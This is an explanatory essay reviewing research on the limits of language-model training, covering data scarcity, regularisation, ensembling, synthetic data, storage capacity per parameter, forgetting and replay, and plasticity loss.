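Villalobos and most of his co-authors worked at the research organisation Epoch AI. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimated that training sets were growing 2.7-fold a year and said that public text could plausibly run out before 2027. That date is close, but outsiders can't easily check the forecast because some leading developers don't publish the size of their training sets. Earlier forecasts set the date too early. In 2022, Villalobos's team predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, but later found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than books and scientific papers.

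The estimate leaves out private text, images, video and anything written by AI. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold roughly a quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using it would also seriously violate people's privacy. Companies could also pay people to write. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

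Villalobos and colleagues concluded that images and video wouldn't prevent a data shortage. Epoch AI later suggested that images and video might make the public stock of data ten or more times larger, if models learn as much from them as from text. But if training sets keep growing 2.7 times a year, a tenfold increase would delay the shortage by only 2.3 years.

A developer who has used all the available text can still make the model bigger. With 300 trillion tokens, this would bring gains equivalent to up to 100 times more compute before they levelled off. Under the original Chinchilla constants, limited data adds only 0.04 to the loss at 300 trillion tokens, compared with 0.163 for Chinchilla itself. If those constants hold at that scale, which is doubtful, the bigger model's loss would be close to the floor, and the shortage of text would raise the average loss only slightly.

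### Stronger weight decay

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, studied how low the loss can go when the text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, the models overfitted. The largest did worse than one with 600 million parameters, even when each size was trained for its best number of epochs, and the lowest loss was about 3.75.

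They then tuned weight decay together with the learning rate and the number of epochs. The best weight decay for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the usual 0.1. The loss now fell steadily with model size, and the tuned models could go through the text twice as many times. With N in billions of parameters, the fitted law is:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Tuning removed the reversal but not the limit on performance. The formula gives a loss of 3.47 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and implies that no model, however large, would get below 3.43 with this method and text.

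Weight decay helps by wearing away weights that training rarely reinforces. Each training step shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. With a learning rate of 0.001, the usual weight decay of 0.1 removes 0.01% per step, and a strong weight decay of 3.2 removes 0.32%. If a weight is useful for only one passage, nothing reinforces it until that passage comes up again. Over 200 steps without reinforcement, it would lose 2% of its size with the usual setting and 47% with the strong one. Weights that common patterns depend on survive because those patterns keep reinforcing them.

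Weight decay may also weaken rare but real patterns, which would help explain why strong weight decay can raise loss. When Lovelace and colleagues trained models for a single epoch, a weight decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every compute budget. But the stronger setting cuts the penalty for repeated text in their scaling law by about 70%, so it should give the lower loss once compute is large enough relative to the amount of text. They tested this with 250 million unique tokens. The table shows the model size and number of epochs their law recommended for each setting, with the resulting loss.

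| Compute (operations) | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10^18 | 350 million, 6 epochs: 3.15 | 350 million, 6 epochs: 3.13 |
| 5 × 10^18 | 700 million, 5 epochs: 3.13 | 550 million, 6 epochs: 3.08 |
| 1 × 10^19 | 3 billion, 2 epochs: 3.14 | 1 billion, 6 epochs: 3.01 |

With the usual setting, more than tripling the compute brought almost no improvement. The other column shows that the model could still learn more from the same text, which a developer who tried only the usual setting might miss. A weight decay of 3.0 reduced overfitting further but made the first epoch even worse, so the best value depends on how scarce the text is.

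### Averaging several models

Kim and colleagues got a lower loss by training several models on the same text and averaging their predictions, which is called ensembling. The models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a loss below 3.43, the limit for a single model of any size.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Data the standard method would need |
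| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard settings | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Tuned weight decay, unlimited model size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | not given |
| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 | not given |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

All the rows except the first are extrapolations. The best ensemble actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, gave the same improvement as having 3.75 times the data.

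Ensembling helps partly because the models make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. Kim and colleagues also cite a theory that each model learns only some of the useful features in the data, so an ensemble learns more of them. Some overfitting can help an ensemble. The best ensembles used models trained with less weight decay and for more epochs, each slightly more overfitted than the best single model.

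Running eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one, but distillation, which trains one model on the output of others, can put most of the benefit into a single small model. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight generate text, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on that text and the original 200 million tokens. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained without distillation. More surprisingly, when a single 300-million-parameter model generated the text, a new model of the same size roughly matched the 3.43 limit.

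These gains might not carry over to the largest models. Kim and colleagues found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but 100 trillion tokens is about 60,000 times more. Their largest model also had seven parameters for every token, whereas the Chinchilla ratio is one for every 20. If a developer had already trained a model at the Chinchilla ratio on all the available text, matching the seven-to-one ratio would require a model 140 times larger. Training it for eight epochs would take about 1,100 times the compute. At the fourfold yearly growth that Kim and colleagues cite, compute would take about five years to increase that much.

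The methods could be useful much sooner for specialist text. When Kim and colleagues continued training an existing model on mathematics, an ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens outperformed ordinary training on the full 73 billion. They estimated a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency.

### Hiding part of the text

Another approach is to change what the model has to predict. An ordinary language model predicts the same tokens from the same preceding text in every epoch. A diffusion language model instead predicts randomly hidden tokens from the visible ones on either side. The share of hidden tokens varies at random from almost none to all of them. Each epoch hides different tokens, which makes the text harder to memorise.

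In July 2025, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* argued that this makes diffusion models better when text is scarce. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, then found that diffusion models consistently overtook ordinary ones if both trained for enough epochs on limited text. The crossover came earlier with larger models and later with more or better text. In their largest comparison, a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook an ordinary one on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code, during a training run of about 150 epochs.

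Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tested whether this advantage depends much on diffusion. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 epochs on 3 billion tokens. One was an ordinary next-token predictor with random earlier tokens hidden from it. Two others used stronger weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off some internal units at each step. The table shows average accuracy on six language tests.

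| Model | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 46.8% |
| Ordinary, with random tokens hidden | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary, 10% dropout | 51.3% |

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, hiding tokens reproduced nearly all of the diffusion model's advantage, and ordinary regularisation did better than either. This suggests that diffusion helps mainly by regularising. Ni and colleagues report instead that adding noise to an ordinary model improves it but can't close the gap. They credit diffusion with other benefits, such as learning to predict tokens in any order and doing more computation per token. The two teams used different models, data and training lengths. Gao and colleagues' diffusion model was also still improving at the time of the comparison, so longer training might have changed the ranking. I would still want to see a diffusion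 model beat a well-regularised ordinary one before crediting diffusion itself.

Their experiments also show that a method can prevent a reversal without helping the model learn much more. Dropout in the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, stopped the held-out loss from rising but hardly improved the test scores.

### Choosing better text

Developers can also get more from each token by choosing better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared the public training sets and open model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 by training small models on many combinations of the two and testing them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10^19 operations, the newer data reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0, and the newer designs by a factor of 3.7.

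Most of that gain must come from the quality of the text, because even the 2019 training set had enough text for a model of this size. At 10^19 operations, the Chinchilla ratio implies a model with about 290 million parameters trained on 5.8 billion tokens, and the 2019 set had about 9 billion. If text and parameters grow together, 12 times the compute corresponds to only about 3.5 times as much of each.

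Patel and Han warn that better data may matter less for large models. Poor text uses up capacity that a small model needs for something useful, but a large model may be able to learn from mediocre text without losing much. Strict filtering also makes the data shortage worse, because a developer who keeps only the best tenth of the text needs ten epochs to train on as many tokens as one epoch of the full text would provide.

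In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that the best way to prepare text depends on scale. They made 23 versions of a web dataset using different filters and rewriting methods, and trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. Their fitted curves often crossed, so the best text for a small model was often not the best for a large one. Small experiments, including Patel and Han's, are therefore a risky guide to what a large developer should do.

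Removing duplicates saved the most compute. According to the fitted curves, removing exact copies left 83% of the text but cut the compute needed for a given loss about 100-fold. Also removing documents at least 70% similar brought the reduction to about 300-fold. I trust the direction of these results but not their size. Ardalani and colleagues also say that the stricter filter needs ten times less compute than removing exact copies, which would make the total reduction 1,000-fold rather than 300-fold. Their estimates of the floor range from 0.05 to 0.50 for versions of the text that differ only in how many duplicates remain, and an error in the floor can greatly change a comparison of compute.

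Whether two texts count as duplicates may also depend on the model. Kazdan and colleagues reported in 2026 that near-duplicates affect larger models more. One plausible reason is that a small model processes two articles about the same event as different text, while a larger one detects that they contain the same facts and learns little from the second. If so, the stock of effectively unique text shrinks as models grow, and estimates based on token counts overstate it.

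### Text written by models

AI can produce enormous amounts of text to train on. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. The simplest method is to have a model rephrase existing documents, for example as questions and answers. The model being trained then gets the same facts in new words, which is presumably better than repeating an exact copy.

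Ardalani and colleagues found that a mixture of rephrased and original text worked better than either alone, and that the best mixture changed with scale. We can use their fitted constants to compare the predicted loss at the top of their experimental range with the prediction for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1:

| Share rewritten as questions and answers | 8 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens |
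| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.99 | 1.80 |
| 33% | 2.55 | 1.66 |
| 67% | 2.43 | 1.72 |
| 100% | 2.56 | 1.71 |

The smaller model does best with two-thirds rewritten text and the larger one with one-third. The second column is an extrapolation to a model 50 times larger than any that was trained, so its exact losses are uncertain.

The best-known danger of synthetic text is model collapse. If each new model trains on the output of the last, rare features of the original text disappear and the output becomes increasingly uniform and unrealistic. Collapse depends largely on whether the synthetic text replaces the real text or is added to it.

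Artificial data adds less error when it is combined with the real data than when it replaces it. Suppose a researcher estimates an average from 100 real readings, each with an error variance of 1, so the expected squared error is 0.01. She then generates 100 artificial readings with the same spread around her estimate, discards the real ones and estimates again. Each round of this adds another 0.01. After ten rounds, counting the real readings as the first, the expected squared error is 0.10, and it keeps growing. If she instead keeps every reading and estimates from all of them together, round k adds only 0.01/k². The expected squared error is then 0.0155 after ten rounds and never exceeds 0.0165.

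Keeping the real data prevents the collapse in this example, but adding artificial readings still doesn't improve on the first estimate, which used the real readings alone. Language models can benefit from artificial text because ordinary training doesn't extract everything a text contains. That is probably why Kim and colleagues could improve a model with text from another model of the same size. They mixed in the original tokens and saw no collapse.

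Synthetic data can contain new information if something outside the model checks it. For example, a developer can test the programs a model writes, or verify its proofs, and keep only the correct ones. This selection adds information that the model didn't have. Villalobos and colleagues point to AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which learned geometry entirely from synthetic problems. They found it less clear that synthetic data would work for ordinary language, where it is much harder to check whether an answer is good. Reinforcement learning relies on similar checks and may have limits of its own.

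### Which remedies raise the ceiling

Private text, images and video mostly delay the shortage, because they add to the stock of data without increasing what a model learns from each token. Repeating data for extra epochs also delays it, but the estimate of 300 trillion tokens already includes this repetition.

Strong weight decay and ensembling lower the best loss a model can reach with a fixed amount of text. Dropout and hiding tokens probably do the same. But each method provides this gain only once. Kim and colleagues' best result was equivalent to having 5.17 times as much data. If that held for the largest models, it would equal about 1.7 years of growth in training sets at 2.7 times a year. These methods also wouldn't lower the loss that models approach as the amount of text increases, which is nearly the same in the fitted laws for all the methods, between 1.89 and 1.96.

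Curation pushes back the limit set by scarce data until the filter discards so much text that the model has to train on the rest too many times. Rephrasing the text also helps, but after enough versions of the same facts, new ones stop helping. Of these remedies, only synthetic data that has been checked for correctness could keep pushing the limit back, because each correct solution can add something that wasn't in the original text. So far, the evidence that this works comes mainly from mathematics, programming and games.

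## How much new information a model can hold

More text helps only if the model has room to store the information in it. A model that kept learning for long enough would eventually fill its parameters. Whether this limits learning in practice depends on how much the parameters can hold and what happens once they are full.

### Counting the bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information models store, using short biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They chose each person's birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer at random. A model can't work out one random fact from another, so it has to store them all, and the amount of information is easy to calculate. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Specifying one of 67,200 possible birth dates takes 16 bits, and choosing among 300 universities takes 8.2 bits. A full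 biography takes 47.6 bits, not counting the name.

They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters, then used the loss on the facts alone to calculate how many bits each model had learned. After seeing every fact 1,000 times, the best models stored just over 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3, whatever its depth or width. Models learned almost every fact when storing them all required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. The facts about ten million people, including their names, amount to about 516 million bits, so a model with 290 million parameters could learn them.

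Models need more parameters to store facts they see less often. When the models saw each fact only 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. This counts every encounter with a fact, so one pass over the web might include a famous fact a million times. Junk text also reduces how much useful information models store. When it made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, the models stored one-twentieth as much of the useful information they had seen 100 times. Starting each useful passage with a special marker, much as a web address distinguishes Wikipedia from spam, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

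In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured storage using random tokens instead of facts. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 704 bits of information with no pattern to learn. They trained models on more and more sequences until the total information stored stopped rising. A model with 6.9 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 sequences. Across model sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the extra precision added very little storage.

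A third measurement, in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026), was much lower, at 0.785 bits per parameter. It came from small two-layer models that had to memorise random answers to arithmetic questions.

| Measurement | Bits per parameter | Storage in a billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Morris and colleagues, random tokens | 3.6 | 450 megabytes |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 250 megabytes |
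| Allen-Zhu and Li, facts seen 100 times | 1 | 125 megabytes |
| Song and Ye, random answers | 0.785 | 98 megabytes |

The differences probably come partly from the amount of training. Morris and colleagues' runs were long enough to go over 36,000 sequences about 57,000 times, compared with 1,000 exposures for the biographies. A model's capacity therefore depends on its training as well as its size.

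A reasonable estimate is that well-trained language models can store 250 to 450 megabytes of information per billion parameters. The weights take up 2,000 megabytes at 16-bit precision. Even at the lower figure, a model could store about 42 million of the invented biographies per billion parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks, though they had to guess how many bits that is.

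### What a full model does

Language models are trained on far more information than they could memorise. Under the original Chinchilla loss floor of 1.69 nats per token, even an ideal predictor would leave about 2.4 bits of each token unpredicted. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is about 49 bits per parameter, while each parameter can store at most about 3.6 bits.

Morris and colleagues studied this situation by training models on deduplicated web text. They counted a passage as memorised only to the extent that the model compressed it better than a reference model that had learned from much more text. This avoids the problem with Tirumala and colleagues' measure, which also counted words that anyone who knows English could guess.

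When trained on little text, the models memorised the passages and predicted new text badly. Once the text contained more information than they could store, they memorised less of each passage and their loss on new text began to fall, which is the second half of double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for every passage has to use the same stored information for many of them, so it stores general patterns that the passages share.

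Song and Ye's arithmetic task shows how much capacity a model can save by learning a pattern. Their models learned to divide in a number system containing only the whole numbers from 0 to 112. The training set had 6,328 questions, and a list of random answers to them would take about 43,000 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, storing that list would require about 55,000 parameters. Yet models with slightly fewer parameters learned to answer nearly all the questions, including ones they had never seen, so they must have learned something that takes less space to store than the list.

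The same experiments show that lack of room can't be the whole explanation. If it were, a model with enough room for the list would memorise it first. Many such models generalised straight away, and only considerably larger ones memorised first and generalised later, a delay called grokking. Song and Ye explain this by speed. The time their models took to memorise random answers was approximately:

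epochs to memorise = 12 × e^(11.1·f)

Here f is the fraction of the model's capacity that the answers would fill. Memorising becomes slow long before that capacity is full. It takes about 37 epochs if the answers would fill a tenth of it, but about 3,100 if they would fill half, and a model may well find the general rule before then. The evidence comes from very small networks doing one kind of arithmetic, but it makes sense that training would settle on whichever solution it reaches first.

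Limited storage therefore gives some protection against overfitting, because it makes memorising the training data slow or impossible, while the model can keep improving by finding patterns.

### Facts that no pattern can replace

A model has to store some facts individually, such as the year a football club was founded, because no rule gives them in the way that a rule for division gives thousands of answers. We would expect limited capacity to affect these facts first.

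In *Beyond Scaling*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before training, how many facts a model will retain. They counted how often each fact appeared in the training text of 24 models. Their measure combines this frequency with the model's size and how specific the connection between the subject and the answer is. For models with more than a billion parameters, it explained over 70% of the variation in accuracy between groups of similar questions.

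How well a model recalls a fact depends heavily on how specifically the training text links the subject to the answer. In an example from the 2025 preprint of the paper, the Hungarian sports club Csepel SC appears in only 398 paragraphs of training text, but 172 of them also mention Budapest. The model named Budapest as the club's home 66% of the time. Paris and Europe appear together in 3.8 million paragraphs, yet the model completed "Paris is located in" with "Europe" only 4% of the time.

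Jiang and colleagues conclude that there is an upper limit on how much knowledge a model can retain from pretraining. Even on the facts that were easiest by their measure, four of the largest models reached only 53% to 63% accuracy. But the Paris question suggests that the test accounts for part of this limit, because a model would naturally answer "France", which is correct but would be scored as wrong. The public models are also several years old.

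Newer and larger models show no such limit. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 93 open models 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The models ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size. Within a tier, accuracy follows an S-curve, so accuracy on common facts levels off while models are only starting to learn the rare ones. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found the same shape when it tested 38 models on scholarly references. A test of only well-known facts would show saturation even though the models were still learning rarer ones.

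Returns still diminish, because each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of percentage points. Better training methods haven't helped much. In Li's data, newer models knew hardly more facts than older ones of the same size, although small models have quickly caught up with older, larger ones on reasoning tests. A developer who wants a model to know many more obscure facts without looking them up seems to have little alternative to making it bigger.

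### Teaching Spanish to a full model

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a nearly full model is trained on new data. They pretrained two models with 6 million parameters each on English, one on 20 tokens per parameter (about 120 million in total) and the other on 17,000 (about 100 billion). They then fine-tuned both on Spanish.

To prevent the models from forgetting English, Marek and colleagues used replay. They added a second term to the loss:

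total loss = loss on the new text + λ × replay loss

The replay loss measures how far the model's predictions on old text have moved since fine-tuning began. At each position, it adds up the following over every token v in the vocabulary:

p_old(v) × ln(p_old(v) / p_new(v))

This quantity is called the KL divergence. Suppose the original model gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, and the fine-tuned model gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.19. It would be zero if the predictions had not changed. The constant λ sets how strongly training resists such changes.

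With replay, the first model learned Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained model couldn't do both. A small λ let it learn Spanish but caused severe forgetting, while a large λ preserved its English but limited how much Spanish it learned.

Marek and colleagues also trained small models on English and Spanish together from the start, in various proportions, until they stopped improving. None reached a low loss in both languages. A model that was merely prone to forgetting could have learned both together, so this is strong evidence that the second model's problem was a lack of capacity.

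The first model had room left, even though 20 tokens per parameter contain far more detail than it could store, because a model doesn't store everything it reads, particularly when it sees most passages only once. Qiu and colleagues compressed models trained at this ratio to about one bit per parameter, well below the 2 to 3.6 bits that a model can hold.

### Why a model can rehearse its own text

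Replay normally requires the old training data, which is often enormous or secret. Marek and colleagues found that text generated by the model works about as well. Pretraining teaches a model to match the probabilities of its training text, so the text it generates freely is similar and covers a similar range of subjects. The generated text doesn't have to be true, because the replay loss only preserves the model's old predictions. Subjects the model rarely writes about are presumably less protected from forgetting.

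In a simple test, researchers taught a model with 2 million parameters to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and do a second kind of addition, one task after another. Under ordinary training, learning each new task erased the model's ability to do the earlier ones. When the model first generated its own examples of the old tasks and trained on those as well, it forgot nothing.

Marek and colleagues also tried a released model, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Developers train a model like this to answer questions, so it isn't obvious how to make it produce text like its pretraining data. They gave it only the marker for the start of a text, and it produced text such as the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and the opening lines of a Python program.

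Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model's Verilog but lowered its average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. Penalising the KL divergence prevented almost all of this decline, whether the penalty was applied on text the model had generated or on another developer's training data. But training the model to predict the other developer's data in the usual way made it forget more than with no replay, probably because that data was also new to it and had to be learned.

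Replay also makes fine-tuning faster because a developer can change the weights in large steps while the model retains most of what it had learned. Without replay, a developer can reduce forgetting by taking smaller steps, but then needs proportionally more of them.

Most of these experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters and only one new task. Marek and colleagues also inferred how full each model was from its size and training instead of measuring the stored information directly. It is therefore hard to say at what point a large model would start to behave like the full one.

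The number of training tokens per parameter gives a rough idea of how full a model is. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,900 per parameter. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, the figure is only 39. Small models trained for a very long time are the most likely to fill up. If a model with a trillion parameters had one spare bit in each, it could store another 21 billion of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, more than two for every person alive. It would need to see each fact many times, but I doubt the largest models will run out of space soon.

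### How far extra size helps

Apart from having more storage, bigger models forget less because new learning interferes less with old. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* cites evidence that in wider networks, the weight changes for one task overlap less with those for another, so learning Spanish disturbs fewer of the weights that English depends on. Pretraining also reduces forgetting, and it helps larger models more. The essay argues that earlier research made forgetting look worse than it is by studying very small networks.

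In Marek and colleagues' experiments, larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had started with the same pretraining loss, but replay mattered much more than size.

Widening a model to reduce forgetting also has diminishing returns. *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* proves this for feed-forward networks, a simpler design than language models use, and confirms it in experiments with wider networks than those in earlier studies. So a developer can't expect to eliminate forgetting just by widening the model.

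Chakraborty and Raghavan (2025) reach a more pessimistic conclusion. In *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning*, they define capacity by the lowest loss a model can achieve on all its tasks so far, accounting for how each task affects the next. They prove that if every new task differs even slightly from the previous ones, this loss eventually grows without limit, whatever the architecture or training method.

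The proof assumes that each new task affects the loss by at least some fixed amount. The result follows largely from this assumption, because anything that keeps growing by a fixed amount will grow without limit. The assumption may not hold if later tasks have more and more in common with earlier ones, as law cases do after the first thousand. We also know without the theorem that a finite model can't store endless unrelated information. The theorem doesn't establish how soon the decline begins, which is the practical question.

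Their experiments are more informative. They trained language models with 8 million and 134 million parameters on Wikipedia, computer code, scientific papers and books in turn, with about 50 billion tokens of each. The combined loss tended to rise as new subjects were added, even when a fifth of the training data came from earlier subjects. The larger model did better throughout. But each subject supplied about 370 tokens per parameter for the larger model and over 6,000 for the smaller. By Marek and colleagues' account, these models would have had little room left for new information, so a much larger model might not decline in the same way.

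### Keeping experience outside the weights

A developer could avoid most of these problems by leaving the weights alone and putting the new information in the model's context, which is the text it processes while answering. For example, a model given a company's style guide can follow it for the rest of the conversation. Because the weights don't change, the model can't lose earlier knowledge, and deleting the guide returns it to exactly its previous state.

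Notes can carry what a model learns this way into later conversations, and most chat platforms now have some form of written memory. Software can also store whole documents and retrieve the relevant ones for the model. Jiang and colleagues recommend retrieval for obscure facts, and it makes sense to look up a club's founding year instead of using parameters to store it.

A context holds very little information compared with the weights. At 2.4 bits per token, a million tokens of text hold about 0.3 megabytes, roughly an eight-hundredth of what a billion-parameter model can store. If a model reserved half of a million-token context for notes and added 2,000 tokens a day, the space would fill in 250 days. The model would then have to condense its notes or move some of them to files. Files can be as large as needed, but the model still has to look for one when it is needed and find the right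 one.

Notes and instructions help quickly, but the benefit doesn't always last. In tests that present new subjects and changing facts in sequence, methods that revise a model's instructions adapt quickly to each stage but do worse on later tasks. Compressing the context makes it more efficient to use but doesn't make the model much better at learning. Among methods that change the weights, training a model to imitate a better-informed version of itself builds up knowledge steadily but has difficulty replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning is better at updating facts but is sensitive to unreliable rewards.

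Notes may be enough for many jobs. An office assistant, for example, mostly needs to know its employer's preferences and where to find documents. Developers also release new models every few months, and a new model can read its predecessor's notes, so the notes only have to make up for the lack of learning until the next release.

Skills are harder to write down than facts. A page of chess advice doesn't make anyone a strong player. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* says there is no general way to transfer what a model learned in one context to others. One promising method is to train the model to make the same predictions without its notes as it made with them. But this puts the new information into the weights, where it takes up capacity and can displace older knowledge.

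## Whether long training makes a model worse at learning new things

Storing new information in the weights only works if further training can still change them usefully. Some networks get worse at learning the longer they train, which is called plasticity loss. This differs from forgetting, because a model may retain the chemistry it learned earlier but learn law poorly afterward.

To test for plasticity loss, researchers train a later copy of a model on a new task and compare its results with those of an earlier copy, or a fresh network with random weights, given the same amount of training on that task. They use the same task because law, for example, may simply be harder to learn than chemistry, so a poor result in law wouldn't prove plasticity loss.

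### Where plasticity loss meets overfitting

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, distinguish two kinds of plasticity loss. A network that loses trainability can no longer fit even its new training data, which is nearly the opposite of overfitting. A network that loses generalisability fits the new training data but does worse on held-out data than a fresh network would, because what it learned before makes it overfit the new task.

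Jordan Ash and Ryan Adams demonstrated the second kind in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019). They trained an image classifier on part of the CIFAR-10 dataset until it stopped improving, then trained it on the whole dataset. Despite the extra training, it did worse on test images than a network that started from random weights and trained only on the whole dataset. The gap was smaller when the initial part was a larger share of the dataset.

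They closed the gap with a method called shrink and perturb, which multiplies every weight by a constant below 1 and then adds a little random noise. This moves the network partly back towards its initial random state, which is apparently enough for it to generalise well again.

### Thousands of small tasks

The best-known evidence of plasticity loss comes from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They paired up 1,000 object classes from ImageNet to make tasks such as telling cats from houses, with about half a million possible pairs. For each task, a network went through 1,200 training images 250 times and classified 200 new ones before moving on to another pair. The tasks don't get harder over time, so falling accuracy means the network is learning less well.

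In the early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, which has no hidden layers, and some did worse. This happened at every learning rate the researchers tried.

In a second experiment, an 18-layer network started with five classes of images and received five more at a time until it had all 100. At each stage, Dohare and colleagues compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same classes. The incrementally trained network was better at first, fell behind after 40 classes and finished 5% less accurate. It kept training on the old classes, so forgetting can't explain the deficit. The researchers also kept the version that did best on held-out images at each stage, which guards against ordinary overfitting.

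The effect can be more severe in reinforcement learning, where a system's own behaviour keeps changing the data it learns from. A simulated ant-like robot got better at walking for about 3 million training steps, then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed every attempt, although its surroundings hadn't changed.

Dohare and colleagues prevented most of this with continual backpropagation. This is ordinary training plus an occasional reset of the units (the network's artificial neurons) that contribute least. The algorithm keeps a running score for each unit:

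score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights)

If a unit usually outputs 2 and the sizes of its outgoing weights add up to 3, its score is about 6. If a unit outputs 0.5 and the sizes of its outgoing weights add up to 0.02, its score is 0.01, and removing it would barely change the network's output. The algorithm gives such a unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the new unit doesn't affect the network's output at first. Its score is now zero, so the algorithm exempts it from further resets until it has had time to become useful.

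In the experiment with 100 classes, the algorithm reset only about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates, which was enough to eliminate the loss of plasticity. On the paired ImageNet tasks, it also worked better than any alternative tested.

These experiments show that deep networks can lose plasticity badly and that this loss is avoidable, but the experiments are a poor guide to language models. The networks were small, and on ImageNet they trained on a few small images hundreds of times before switching abruptly to an unrelated task. A language model usually makes one pass through a huge variety of text. Dohare and colleagues also write that plasticity loss may not occur over a small number of tasks, and language models normally go through only a few stages of training.

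### Language models that are harder to fine-tune

Some language models do worse in a later stage of training if the first stage lasts too long. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters whose developers released copies from many points in pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned these copies to follow instructions, choosing the best learning rate for each.

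Before fine-tuning, the copies with more pretraining were always better. After fine-tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens was 3% worse at following instructions than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion, and 2% worse on a test of science questions. Overall it did about as well as a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of its pretraining brought no benefit that remained after fine-tuning. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, though the name is too strong for a drop of 2% or 3%. They did not find the effect in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

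Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. To test this, they pretrained small models on 4 to 128 billion tokens and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to the models that had trained for longer. In an invented example, three models pretrained for progressively longer have losses of 3.00, 2.90 and 2.85, and the same amount of change to their weights adds 0.10, 0.14 and 0.24. Their losses are then 3.10, 3.04 and 3.09, so the second model ends up best. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and in small models it produced the same pattern when the learning rate was high enough.

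Springer and colleagues point out a weakness in the OLMo comparison. Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, so the later copies had a lower learning rate as well as more training text. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that the lower learning rate is what makes models fragile.

The argument depends on sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the model's current weights. If the weights move a distance x from a minimum in the sharpest direction, the loss rises by about half the sharpness times x². For x = 0.1, a sharpness of 10 adds 0.05 to the loss and a sharpness of 40 adds 0.20. In simple forms of training, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches 2 divided by the learning rate, so a lower learning rate allows higher sharpness. No one has proved that language models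 follow this rule exactly, but several studies have found that their sharpness rises when the learning rate falls.

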